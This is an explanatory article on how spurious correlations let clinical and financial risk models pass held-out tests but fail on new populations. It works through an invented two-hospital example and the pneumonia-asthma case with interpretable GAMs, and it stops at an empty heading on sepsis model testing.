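# Spurious correlations in medical, credit and insurance risk models: how they pass testing, fail on new populations and are found

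## What makes a correlation spurious, and why a held-out test misses it

Hospitals, lenders and insurers use statistical models to calculate risk scores from a person's records, such as the chance that a patient will die before discharge, a borrower will stop paying or a policyholder will run up large bills. Developers fit such a model to past cases with known outcomes, and staff then apply it to people whose outcomes are still unknown. This works as long as the new cases resemble the old ones in the respects the model relies on. A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the outcome in the past cases but does not hold under the conditions in which people use the model.

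Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, trace the problem of models failing at new sites to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which then failed on data from elsewhere. Some twenty years later, Tim de Dombal doubted that anyone could ever build a diagnostic engine from one site's data that worked at other sites, because how common diseases are and how they present vary so much from place to place.

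### From a table of past cases to a score

A tabular model takes one row of named features as input, such as age, a laboratory value or a count of late payments. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) note in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* that these features have usually been extracted from raw material already, like a coded answer to a survey question, whereas image and text models work on the raw signal. The model may be a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability, or a set of gradient-boosted trees, which are many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before.

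One column of the table is the label, the recorded outcome that the model has to predict. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predicted risks fit the labels as closely as possible, regardless of why a feature is correlated with the label. Some features are proxies, recorded quantities that stand in for unrecorded ones, and a label can be a proxy too.

To test the model, developers usually set aside a random part of the table's rows, say a fifth, before training starts. Because the split is random, the two parts follow the same distribution. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) calls this internal validation. External validation tests the finished model on people from another place, period or setting. The paper's example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour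 is malignant. Its developers used data on 5,909 people recruited between 1999 and 2012, and a later study tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. For a model that predicts death, it is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died got a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survived, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. ADNEX reached 0.91 in its external test. Only the order of the scores matters, so, as Van Calster and colleagues point out, dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change its AUROC, even though a woman at very high risk of cancer would then be advised against advanced surgery.

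AUROC does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs. The crudest check of calibration divides the number of observed events by the sum of the predicted risks. A model can rank patients well and be badly calibrated, or the other way round. Once a hospital picks a threshold above which a patient counts as high-risk, it can compute the positive predictive value, the share of high-risk patients who have the outcome, and the sensitivity, the share of patients with the outcome whom the model marked high-risk.

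### Two hospitals and one test order

In an invented hospital A, 100 of 1,000 patients die. Its records contain a flag for whether a doctor ordered a certain blood test. Doctors there order the test when a patient looks unwell, so the flag is present for 80 of the 100 patients who die and for only 90 of the 900 who survive. A model with this one feature learns a risk of 47% for patients with the flag (80 of 170 die) and 2.4% for patients without it (20 of 830 die).

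The flag ranks patients well. Among pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, only the one who died has the flag in 72% (0.8 × 0.9), and the two tie in 26%. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85. It is also 0.85, apart from chance variation, on held-out patients from hospital A, because the same doctors ordered the test for them because of the same worries.

Hospital B orders the test for half of all patients regardless of risk, perhaps as part of an admission panel. It also has 100 deaths per 1,000, and its patients may be just as ill.

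| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 1,000 patients | 100 | 100 |
| Deaths with the flag | 80 | 50 |
| Survivors with the flag | 90 | 450 |
| Actual risk with the flag | 47% | 10% |
| Actual risk without the flag | 2.4% | 10% |
| Deaths the model predicts | 100 | 247 |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.50 |

At B the flag carries no information, so the AUROC falls to that of a coin toss. The model goes on assigning 47% to everyone with the flag, and there are now 500 such people: 500 × 0.47 plus 500 × 0.024 comes to about 247 predicted deaths, two and a half times the true number. With a threshold anywhere between the two predicted risks, the positive predictive value drops from 47% to 10%. Accuracy, the share of patients classified correctly, drops from 89% to 50%. Gardner and colleagues call that difference the shift gap: accuracy on the new population minus accuracy on held-out data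 from the training population, here minus 39 percentage points. (Accuracy is a poor guide with rare outcomes, though. A rule that marks nobody as high-risk would score 90% at both hospitals.)

A larger held-out set would only have given a more precise estimate of the 0.85. Worse, held-out testing can lead developers to choose the spurious feature. Suppose the records also include a sign of failing circulation, present at both hospitals in 70% of the patients who die and 20% of those who survive, so that its AUROC is 0.75 at both. A developer at A who can keep only one feature and chooses by held-out performance will keep the test order.

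Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, showed the same thing with a small neural network trained on drawings of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with that layout but no better than chance when the shapes were moved, because it had learned to classify them by location. At least three rules fit the training pictures (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no test on pictures of the same kind can show which rule the network learned.

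Splitting the data by time or place instead of at random helps only in part. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* advises against such splits at the development stage, because a model built on older years may not reflect current patients and care, and a test on older years describes past patients. A split by time can also reveal only changes that have already happened. If hospital A had ordered the test in the same way for ten years, the flag would have predicted as well in the last of those years as in a random fifth of the rows.

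### Spurious for whom

In statistics, "spurious" has a settled meaning, which *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives as a non-causal correlation that arises by chance or because a third variable drives both quantities. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the term differently. Of the 287 papers that Bell and Wang coded, 44% treated a correlation as spurious because it does not generalise to new data, 36% because it is irrelevant to the task, and only 4% invoked causality.

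A correlation can be spurious in one sense but not the other. In Bell and Wang's example, the moon's phase drives both the tides and the brightness of the night. Brightness does not affect the tides, so the correlation between them is spurious in the statistical sense, but a model that predicted tides from brightness might do fairly well as long as the moon kept driving both. Similarly, late payments can be a sound basis for predicting default even if they don't cause it, provided that the relationship between the two stays the same.

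*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines spurious correlations by the purpose of the task. A task maps a set of input features to a target, and the relevant features are those people intend the solution to rely on. A correlation between any other feature and the target is spurious. Some spurious correlations exist in the world. For example, water birds tend to appear against water, but the background doesn't help someone who wants the bird recognised by its body. Others come from how the data was collected, as when only the water-bird pictures carry a photographer's signature. In the paper's terms, a shortcut exists only when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation, so the correlation can be present in the data without causing harm.

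The test-order flag is a good feature for a model that hospital A plans to use on its own wards next month, and dropping it would reduce accuracy. Cho (2024), in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, makes the same point with a bird detector for forest photographs. A horizontal branch near the bottom of a picture suggests that the photographer framed a perched bird. This clue helps when leaves hide most of the bird, but it fails indoors. Lasko and colleagues go further, objecting to calling such use of process information cheating, since a radiologist also wants to know who ordered the film and why. They expect that removing every unstable pattern could be disastrous for performance.

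The objection is fair, but it holds only while the process stays the same. No model can predict well after every possible change, as Cho shows with a short construction. For any yes-or-no outcome, there could be a new population in which the probability of "yes" at each set of feature values is one minus what it was in training. The better a model has learned the old population, the worse it does on the new one. Because the same feature can be sound at one hospital and spurious at another, anyone who calls a correlation spurious has to name a deployment population, meaning the people, place, period and practice to which someone applies the model after training. Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely name one.

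### What can change between two populations

Training data come from one joint distribution p(x, y), where x is a person's features and y is the label, and deployment data come from another. Gardner and colleagues divide the possible differences into three types. Covariate shift is a change in p(x), how common the feature values are. Label shift is a change in p(y), how common the outcome is. Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), the risk for given feature values. They add that real cases are almost always an unknown mixture of the three.

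The two-hospital model shows how differently these behave. Let a third hospital have sicker patients, with 400 flags per 1,000, and let the risks stay at 47% and 2.4%. This is covariate shift with p(y | x) intact. The model predicts about 203 deaths and about 203 occur. (The death rate has doubled along the way, which shows how readily the categories mix.)

If a fourth hospital has only 50 deaths per 1,000 patients, but the flag still marks 80% of those who die and 10% of those who survive, the AUROC remains 0.85 because it depends only on those two percentages. However, the model predicts about 84 deaths where 50 occur. Cho describes the same error in a model for diagnosing COVID-19 from symptoms, which was trained in the winter of 2021 and used in the winter of 2024. Far fewer people had the disease by then, so the model overestimates everyone's risk. Anyone who knows the new base rate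 can correct the error simply by substituting it for the old one and leaving the rest of the model alone.

Hospital B offers no such cure. The death rate there is the same as at A, so p(y) has not moved. The flag has become more common, from 17% to 50% of patients, and the risk that goes with it has collapsed. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, describe this kind of change exactly. Let V be the suspect attribute, in their case a patient's sex in the diagnosis of pneumonia from chest X-rays. They hold p(y) fixed and let only p(V | y) vary, that is, how often the attribute occurs among people with and without the outcome. If R(v, y) is the model's average error among people with attribute v and outcome y, the total error is

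error = Σ over y of p(y) × [ p(V=0 | y) × R(0, y) + p(V=1 | y) × R(1, y) ].

For the test-order model, R is 1 for patients who die without the flag and for patients who survive with it, and 0 for everyone else. At A the sum is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.11, and at B it is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.50. If a model instead errs equally often with and without the attribute within each outcome group, changing p(V | y) does not change the sum. Makar and D'Amour call such a model risk invariant and show that, in their setting, every model that does not use the shortcut is risk invariant.

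### Overfitting, leakage and bad labels

Three other faults also produce models that look better than they are, and the remedies differ.

A model overfits when it relies on patterns that exist in the training data only by chance. If the three patients in the training set who were born on 4 March all died, a flexible enough model may predict death for anyone born on that day. Held-out patients born on 4 March die at the ordinary rate, so a held-out test exposes the fault. Not every model gets such a test, and *Methodological guidance on clinical prediction models in mental health research* found published models for which no separate validation set was described. The test-order flag differs from the birthday because the pattern behind it is real and continues to hold for new patients at hospital A.

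Label leakage is harder to catch. It means using information that exists only because someone already knows or suspects the outcome. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, deliberately created this fault using data from 422,534 admissions to one Boston medical centre. They predicted death in hospital from only the billing codes for diagnoses, which the hospital finalises after discharge. Three types of model reached AUROCs between 0.971 and 0.976 on held-out data. The most heavily weighted codes included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. Splitting the data by date did not expose the leak, because the hospital still finalised its codes after discharge in the later years. Ramadan and colleagues then reviewed 100 published prediction studies on data from the same source. Of the 92 that predicted something within the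 current admission, 37 (40.2%) used such codes.

A model of that kind fails at its own hospital on the first day of live use, even if the population hasn't changed, because the codes are not there yet. The usual advice is the "no time machine" rule, which is to use nothing recorded after the moment of prediction. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues that this is too simple. An example from Lasko and colleagues shows why. Fever and a racing heart may precede the formal label of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but still appear so late that any clinician at the bedside already knows. The test order is a leak in the wide sense, because a doctor's suspicion put it in the record, and it is also spurious at hospital B, because its meaning depends on ordering habits.

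When a label is badly chosen, the fault is in the column that the model predicts. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* gives the example of records that count an untested patient as negative. A negative label may then mean only that the patient wasn't tested, although everyone reads it as meaning that the patient doesn't have the disease. A model can predict such a label accurately and with good calibration at many hospitals that test in the same way, so moving it between them doesn't reveal the fault. Only a better measurement of the disease can reveal it.

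### Where such features come from

Treatment is a common source of spurious correlations. If hospitals treat patients with a dangerous condition early and aggressively, fewer of them die, and the condition is then associated with lower risk in the records. The best-known example is asthma in pneumonia patients. Because the association depends on that care, it is wrong for a patient who would not get it.

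Staff behaviour also leaves traces in the data, such as the test order in the invented example. Lasko and colleagues warn that a flexible model can learn the significance of a laboratory test being done on a weekend or ordered by a particular physician. Clinicians measure what they suspect, so both recorded and missing values can reflect what they already thought about the patient. Some labels also depend partly on clinicians' decisions, as sepsis labels do when they draw on blood cultures and antibiotics. For such labels, *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* recommends repeating the analysis with definitions that leave out antibiotics, to check whether the model still performs well.

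A correlation can also arise from how people were selected into the data. Suppose that among 1,000 people, 100 have one illness and 100 have another, independently, so that 10 have both. A clinic that sees everyone with at least one of the two illnesses, and nobody else, has 190 patients. Of its 100 patients with the first illness, 10% have the second. All 90 of the others have the second, because they would not be patients otherwise. The first illness therefore appears to give near-perfect protection against the second in the clinic's data, although the two are unrelated in the full population. A lender has the same kind of problem whenever it trains a model on repayment records, which exist only for the applicants it accepted.

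Recording habits are the easiest of these sources to measure. Guo, Morse and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes*, compared a children's hospital in Toronto (59,298 admissions) with one in California (24,639). Blood tests pointed to abnormal kidney function in 7.7% of admissions in Toronto and 9.2% in California, but a diagnosis code for acute kidney injury appeared in 0.3% and 4.6%. Test results showing high potassium were more frequent in Toronto (9.2% against 6.5%), while the diagnosis code for it was more than ten times as frequent in California. The Toronto hospital also ran fewer laboratory tests per day of stay. A missing kidney code is therefore much weaker evidence about a child's kidneys in Toronto than in California, and a model trained at one hospital would give it the wrong weight at the other. Guo and colleagues trained no model, so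 how much accuracy it would lose is unknown.

### What a full demonstration needs

A fall in performance at a new hospital is only weak evidence of a spurious correlation, because it could have other causes. The model may have been overfitted to the original data, or the new site may define the outcome differently or report a laboratory value in other units. Outcomes may also be harder to predict in the new mix of patients, or an unrecorded cause of the outcome may be more common there. Lasko and colleagues know of no experiment that measures how much of the usual loss comes from avoidable errors, such as overfitting and mismatched units, and how much from real differences between sites. To show that a spurious correlation caused the fall, an investigator has to establish three things.

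The model must use the feature, since it may give no weight to a correlation in the training data. Investigators can check this by reading a glass-box model, whose whole calculation a person can follow directly (a sum of one curve per feature, for instance). With other models, they can remove or scramble the feature and see whether the predictions change, or use feature attribution, a family of methods that divide a single prediction among the inputs.

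For a correlation to count as spurious, the association between the feature and the label must differ between the training data and the deployment population. Tabulating the outcome rate at each value of the feature in both will show the difference, which is 47% against 10% in the invented case. A change only in how common the feature is does not count.

The change must also cause the loss. This is the hardest part to establish, because hospitals, years and loan books differ in many ways at once. It is easy in the invented case, since the model has only one feature and nothing else that affects its errors changed. In a real case, the closest test is to rebuild the model without the suspect feature and compare both versions on the original and new populations. If the version without the feature scores a little lower on the original population but loses much less on the new one, as the circulation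 sign does by scoring 0.75 at both hospitals, the feature accounts for the difference. If both versions lose the same amount, something else caused the loss, even if the feature looks odd.

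## Reading a pneumonia model line by line

In the mid-1990s, doctors and computer scientists in Pittsburgh wanted a model to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Most people are more comfortable at home, and *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) cites an estimate that hospital care cost 18 to 28 times as much.

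The group's first data came from 78 American hospitals and covered July 1987 to December 1988. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, describe 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia, about 11% of whom died in hospital. Each row had 46 features, such as age, existing diseases, vital signs, laboratory values and X-ray findings. The group trained eight kinds of model on a random 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. (The recorded values were the most abnormal ones from the first 48 hours in hospital, so some may postdate the admission decision that the model was meant to support.)

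### The rule about asthma

One of the eight methods learned if-then rules. An example rule in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) classes a patient under 23 whose blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5 as low-risk. The doctors wanted no more than about 1% of the "low-risk" patients to die, so the program penalized a death in that group much more heavily than a needless admission. With a penalty ratio of 30 to 1, the rules marked 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients, about a third, as low-risk, making them possible candidates for home care. Of these, 15 died, which was within the doctors' limit.

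*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that someone reading the program's rules found HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x), meaning that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. The paper's explanation is that hospitals knew this and usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died.

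The group had planned a clinical trial, and the neural networks were strong candidates because they were the most accurate models. Nobody could read what a network had learned, but the group assumed the networks had picked up the asthma pattern from the same records. They knew several ways to repair that fault, such as retraining without the asthma patients or without the asthma column, but they worried about faults they hadn't found. If pregnant women also got aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might recommend sending them home. The group kept the networks out of the trial and went ahead with readable models such as logistic regression. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but its asthma weight was a single number that anyone could see and change.

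Using logistic regression instead of the neural network sacrificed little accuracy on these patients. Caruana and colleagues put the network's advantage at about 0.02 in AUROC, although it was much larger on the project's other dataset (0.86 against 0.77). The 1997 evaluation by Cooper and colleagues compared eight models by the death rate among patients predicted to survive, and the rates were all within one percentage point of one another.

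The story of the asthma rule rests on the account of Caruana, who worked on the project, because neither of the two papers from the 1990s prints the rule. The pattern itself is well supported, since later models fitted to the same patients also show it. The explanation is less well supported. The 2015 paper states it as fact, but in a conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls the doctors saying only that the pattern was "probably" true. They also suggested a second cause, that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner. None of these accounts reports how many of the asthma patients went to intensive care or how early they arrived.

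### A model made of curves

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients with a generalized additive model (GAM). Logistic regression gives each feature one weight, so the log-odds of death can only rise or fall in a straight line with, say, temperature. A GAM gives each feature a curve instead:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

Here E[y] is the predicted risk p, and g converts it to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The constant β₀ sets the average risk, and each f is the curve for one feature. To score a patient, one reads the value off each curve and adds up the values. In a GAM, each value is that feature's contribution to the prediction, whereas black-box models need methods such as SHAP and LIME to estimate the contributions.

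About 10.9% of the patients died, which corresponds to a constant of −2.1 in log-odds. At age 86 the age curve adds 0.35. If every other term is zero, the total is −1.75, or a risk of about 15%. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) fitted a GAM to the same data and found that asthma lowered the odds of death by 20%, a change of −0.22 in log-odds. The predicted risk for an 86-year-old with asthma is therefore about 12%.

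Some features matter only in combination, so Caruana and colleagues used an extended version called GA²M, which adds terms for pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

People can also inspect each pair term as a heat map. The one for age and cancer shows why pairs are useful. Risk rises with age in patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest, perhaps because childhood cancers differ from adult ones.

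The curves come from boosted trees. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which each tree can use only one feature. A tree for age splits the patients into a few age ranges, then slightly raises the score where the current predictions are too low and lowers it where they are too high. The next tree does the same for another feature, and the program cycles through all the features many times. Adding up all the age trees gives the age curve, which is a staircase with many small steps. For the pneumonia model, Caruana and colleagues repeated the fitting on 100 resampled versions of the data, averaged the results and used their spread as error bars. They then looked for pairs of features that helped explain what the single-feature curves had missed, and kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which brought the model to 56 terms.

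The GA²M reached an AUROC of 0.857 on the test patients, compared with 0.854 for the GAM without pairs, 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for random forests (averages of many large trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. These differences are small, but the advantage over logistic regression held up when Chang and colleagues split the same data at random five times. The tree-based GAM averaged 0.853 and logistic regression 0.837. Much of the advantage seems to come from the shape of the curves. The logistic regression used ranges that doctors had set by hand, such as ages 69 to 72, and the GA²M's AUROC fell by about 0.01 when Caruana and colleagues gave it the same ranges.

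### The other odd curves

The asthma pattern was clear in the refitted model, which also predicted lower risk for patients with a history of chest pain or chronic lung disease. Lengerich and colleagues put the reductions in the odds of death at more than 30% for chest pain and 18% for chronic lung disease, so the chest pain effect is larger than the one for asthma. Caruana's 2017 abstract adds heart disease to the list. The 1990s rule learner had found none of these additional patterns, which lends some support to the group's worry that the networks might contain other such patterns.

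Caruana and colleagues guess that, as with asthma, these patients have lower risk because they seek care earlier and get more of it. That explanation is doubtful for chest pain. The only chest-pain feature in the 1997 list is pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that comes from the lining around the lungs, and pneumonia itself can cause it. A symptom of the current illness could go with lower risk for reasons other than a long history of medical attention, for example because it brings people to hospital on the first day. Interpreting a curve requires knowing what the column contains, and two papers on the same data describe this one differently.

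Blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory measure that rises when the kidneys fail, is recorded as zero for most patients, though no living person has a true value of zero. Caruana and colleagues explain that the records use zero when nobody ran the test or someone assumed the result was normal. The model assigns these patients a lower risk, which they think suggests that doctors don't order the test for patients who look healthy. The zero would then be similar to the test-order flag at the invented hospital A. However, according to a note in the 1997 paper, the database also records every value in the normal range as zero. A normal result is a sign of healthy kidneys at any hospital, but a missing result is a sign of health only where doctors order the test selectively. The curve combines the two, so it can't show how much each contributes to the lower risk.

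The heart rate curve is high for very slow and very fast heart rates but shows no detail between 40 and 120 beats per minute. Caruana and colleagues found that 91% of patients had a heart rate of zero in the data and none had a value between 40 and 120, because the database had stored all normal rates as zero. This does no harm on test patients coded the same way. But if a hospital entered 85 as 85, the model would score most of its patients using a part of the curve that is based on no patient data.

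The risk the model assigns to age is flat up to 50, then climbs, with small jumps at 67 and 86, and drops after 100. Retirement might explain the jump at 67, since it changes people's activity and insurance, and the jump at 86 might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. Caruana and colleagues think the drop after 100 is probably overfitting, because so few patients were that old.

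### Predicting under current care and deciding care

The asthma pattern would pass any test on patients who get the usual care. Asthma patients did die less often, so giving them a lower risk makes the model more accurate, and it would stay accurate as long as hospitals kept treating them the same way. Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for future care should want the asthma term in the model. But it is a mistake to use the prediction to decide whether an asthma patient gets that care, because the lower risk depends on the patient getting it.

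Write a for the care that a patient receives. The risk that the model learns is an average over the care that patients like this one got in the training data:

P(death | x) = Σ over a of P(a | x) × P(death | x, a)

An admission decision needs two of the numbers inside the sum, the risk if the patient stays in hospital and the risk if the patient goes home. With invented figures for two groups:

| | Patients with asthma | Other patients |
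|---|---|---|
| Usual care | Intensive care | Ordinary ward |
| Risk of death under usual care | 8% | 10% |
| Risk of death at home | 25% | 12% |
| Extra deaths per 100 patients sent home | 17 | 2 |

A model trained on these hospital records learns the 8% and 10% death rates, which are both correct. A hospital that used the model to send the lowest-risk patients home would start with the asthma group, who benefit far more from hospital care than the others. Their death rate would then rise from 8% to 25%, while the model still predicted 8%. This is concept shift, and the hospital would have caused it by acting on the model's predictions.

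No statistical method could have found the third row from the project's first dataset, because every patient in it was in hospital. Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledged in 1995 that their model could only learn the risk of death in hospital. The 1997 paper explained that estimating risk at home required assuming that a patient with a very low risk in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption probably fails for asthma. The paper also explained that the ideal remedy, a trial that sends patients home or to hospital at random, would be unethical. It proposed instead giving the model to some doctors and not others, at random, and comparing how their patients fared.

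For the 2005 study, Cooper and colleagues used new records on 2,287 patients in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, some treated in hospital and some at home. They also widened the label, because doctors consider more than death when they decide on admission. A patient now had a "dire outcome" after dying within 30 days, suffering a severe complication, or going straight to intensive care because of respiratory failure, cardiac arrest or shock. This helps with the asthma problem, since a patient whom intensive care rescued from respiratory failure no longer counts as a good outcome. But a patient who went to intensive care as a precaution and did well there still looks low-risk. And because doctors chose who went home, the records still don't show what would have happened to the hospital patients if they had been treated at home.

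The neural network was never used on patients, so the group avoided the harm it expected from the asthma effect. We don't know how large that harm would have been. An effect of −0.22 would change the decision only for patients near the cut-off. With a cut-off of 1%, for example, a patient whose predicted risk fell from 1.2% to 0.96% because of asthma would go home, while a patient at 5% would stay in hospital with or without asthma. The danger is that a patient's risk at home is unknown and could be many times higher than the model's figure.

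### Deleting and redrawing a curve

A GAM makes it easy to repair the asthma term, either by deleting it or by redrawing its curve by hand so that asthma raises the score. Deleting the term sets its contribution to zero for everyone. This doesn't change the average score over the training patients, because Caruana and colleagues shift each curve to average zero over those patients.

Deleting a term from a finished model leaves the other curves unchanged, but dropping the column and refitting changes them, because correlated features absorb part of the missing feature's effect. The pneumonia data contain an extreme example. According to the 1997 feature list, one feature counts how many diseases a patient has from a list of ten that includes asthma. Subtracting the other nine disease flags from that count gives the asthma flag. An additive model without an asthma column could therefore reproduce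 the old asthma effect exactly, by taking 0.22 off the score for every disease in the count and adding 0.22 back for each of the other nine that the patient has. Training might not find exactly that solution, but nothing prevents it, and the result would be much harder to spot than a bar labelled "asthma".

This is why Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, tells developers to keep the offending features in the model while it trains and to edit them afterwards. Each feature's own curve then captures its effect, and the developer can remove the effect by editing that curve. Some of the effect may remain, because asthma patients may also have a flag for chronic lung disease, which lowers their score through a separate curve. Pair terms can also hold part of the effect, since weight can shift between a feature's own curve and its pairs without changing any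 prediction. According to Caruana's slides, the fitting method is designed to keep as much as possible in the single curves.

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduces GAM Changer, a tool for doctors to make such edits without writing code. It shows one curve at a time. The user selects part of the curve and can drag it up or down, replace it with a straight line, level it, delete it, or make it rise steadily with as little change as possible. After each edit, the tool recalculates accuracy and shows which kinds of patients are affected. It also keeps a log so the user can undo any edit.

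Wang and colleagues worked with a physician to edit a GAM trained on the pneumonia data. They removed the asthma effect, smoothed the jump in predicted risk at age 86 and levelled the drop after age 100. The last edit lowered accuracy by 0.0004 and mostly affected women, who more often live past 100. They call the asthma edit conservative because it gives asthma patients an average risk, when their real risk without special care may well be higher.

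They also edited a model that predicted whether children would receive treatment for sepsis, based on 26,564 patients at one large hospital. The predicted risk dipped at temperatures between 103 and 104 °F. The team flattened the dip because they suspected that doctors were waiting to see whether fever medicine worked, which pushed treatment outside the period the model covered. Where the data were inconclusive, the physician preferred to overestimate risk rather than underestimate it, since missing a case of sepsis is worse than a false alarm. The team noted that the opposite preference might apply to prostate cancer screening.

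Held-out accuracy is little help in judging these edits. The held-out patients received the same care as the training patients, so removing a pattern that came from that care should make the model slightly worse on them, even if the edit is right for the new purpose. The correct height of the asthma bar isn't in the data either, so an edit replaces a number from the records with someone's judgement. One of the seven data scientists who tried the tool worried that people could draw in whatever relationship they liked.

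### Treatment thresholds that show up as dips

Lengerich and colleagues used such patterns to look for places where treatment changes abruptly. Doctors often base treatment decisions on round numbers. If they start a strong treatment once a laboratory value passes 5, for example, patients just above 5 may do better than patients just below it, and the risk curve will drop there even though the illness is more severe. The researchers simulated different treatment effects, with doctors who followed a threshold strictly or loosely, and found two kinds of artefact: sudden jumps, and humps where risk peaks and then falls.

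In the pneumonia data, risk jumps when systolic blood pressure falls below 80 mmHg. Creatinine levels above 5 mg/dL are associated with better survival, even though they indicate advanced kidney failure.

To find jumps automatically, Lengerich and colleagues replaced the step at each point of a curve with a straight slope and checked how much worse the model then fit the outcomes. To find humps, they looked for places where the curve changes direction. They applied both tests to three versions of an intensive care database from one hospital system, together spanning about three decades. In all three, the risk of death falls once blood sodium passes 150 mEq/L, so patients above 155 appear safer than patients at 145. In the newest version, risk peaks at a creatinine level between 3 and 5 mg/dL and then drops.

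The newest version also records treatments, which makes this better evidence than the asthma story. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes to patients with very high sodium, and use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6. So treatment changes at roughly the same levels as risk does. This is still an observational match at one hospital, and the authors say that proving cause would require prospective studies.

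The comparison over time also shows the curves shifting as care changes. High blood urea nitrogen added a lot of risk in the earliest data but only a little in the latest, and jumps at ages 50, 55 and 60 have smoothed out. But the creatinine hump has become more pronounced. The curves of a model fitted to the earliest data would therefore no longer match the latest patients. Lengerich and colleagues fitted a new model to each period and did not test an earlier model on later patients, so they can't say how much accuracy it would have lost.

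### Equally accurate models with different curves

Reading a model this way assumes that its curves reflect the data. Chang and colleagues tested this by fitting several kinds of GAM to ten datasets, including the pneumonia one. The average AUROCs of the best four kinds were within 0.2 percentage points of each other, yet their curves could show contradictory patterns. On records of criminal defendants, one GAM showed no effect of race on reoffending and another showed a strong one.

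Some of the disagreement arises because certain methods can't fit sharp changes in risk. In one intensive care dataset, someone had filled in missing values of an oxygen measure with the average, 332. Doctors usually skip this measurement in healthier patients, so the risk drops sharply at exactly 332. Tree-based GAMs fit the drop, but GAMs built from splines, which are smooth curves, could not, and they underestimated the risk of other patients with values between 300 and 600.

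Tree-based GAMs have the opposite weakness, because they can draw jumps where the true risk is smooth. They also showed dips in risk near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, which Chang and colleagues attribute to treatment thresholds. But when the researchers generated artificial outcomes from a known smooth curve, the tree-based models still drew a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. The threshold findings of Lengerich and colleagues could have the same problem, since they also used tree-based GAMs. Their error bars come from refitting the same kind of model to resampled patients, so they reflect chance variation but not bias from the method itself.

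A model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its curves are right. Chang and colleagues used artificial outcomes for the pneumonia patients to measure how closely each method recovered the true curves in its worst case, on a scale from 0 for the worst method to 100 for the best. The main tree-based GAM scored 40 and the spline GAM 3.6, although their AUROCs on the real outcomes were 0.853 and 0.852.

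The asthma effect appeared in a rule learner, logistic regression and tree-based GAMs, and Lengerich and colleagues report that the effects of existing diseases don't depend on the type of model. Finer details, such as the jumps at ages 67 and 86, are less certain because they don't have this support.

A flat curve doesn't prove that a model is unbiased either. Chang and colleagues compared two tree-based GAMs on the defendant data, one that cycled through all the features and one that always chose the most useful feature next. The second showed almost no effect of race, but they warn that such a model may have picked up racial differences through correlated features, which a reader looking only at the race curve would miss.

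Models also get harder to read as they grow. Caruana and colleagues fitted a second GA²M to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 4,456 terms, so they showed only the six largest contributions for each of three patients. They noticed, among other patterns, that 100 to 200 outpatient visits in a year lowered the predicted risk, because many of those patients came in for regular dialysis.

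Reading a GAM shows how that model uses a feature, such as whether the pneumonia model lowers the score for asthma. This is the first of three things needed to show that a spurious correlation caused a failure. The other two are that the association differs in the deployment population and that the difference reduces accuracy. Showing those requires patients from somewhere else or under different care, but every patient used to test these pneumonia GAMs came from the same 78 hospitals and the same eighteen months as the patients used to train them.

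## Independent tests of a sepsis model in use at hundreds of hospitals

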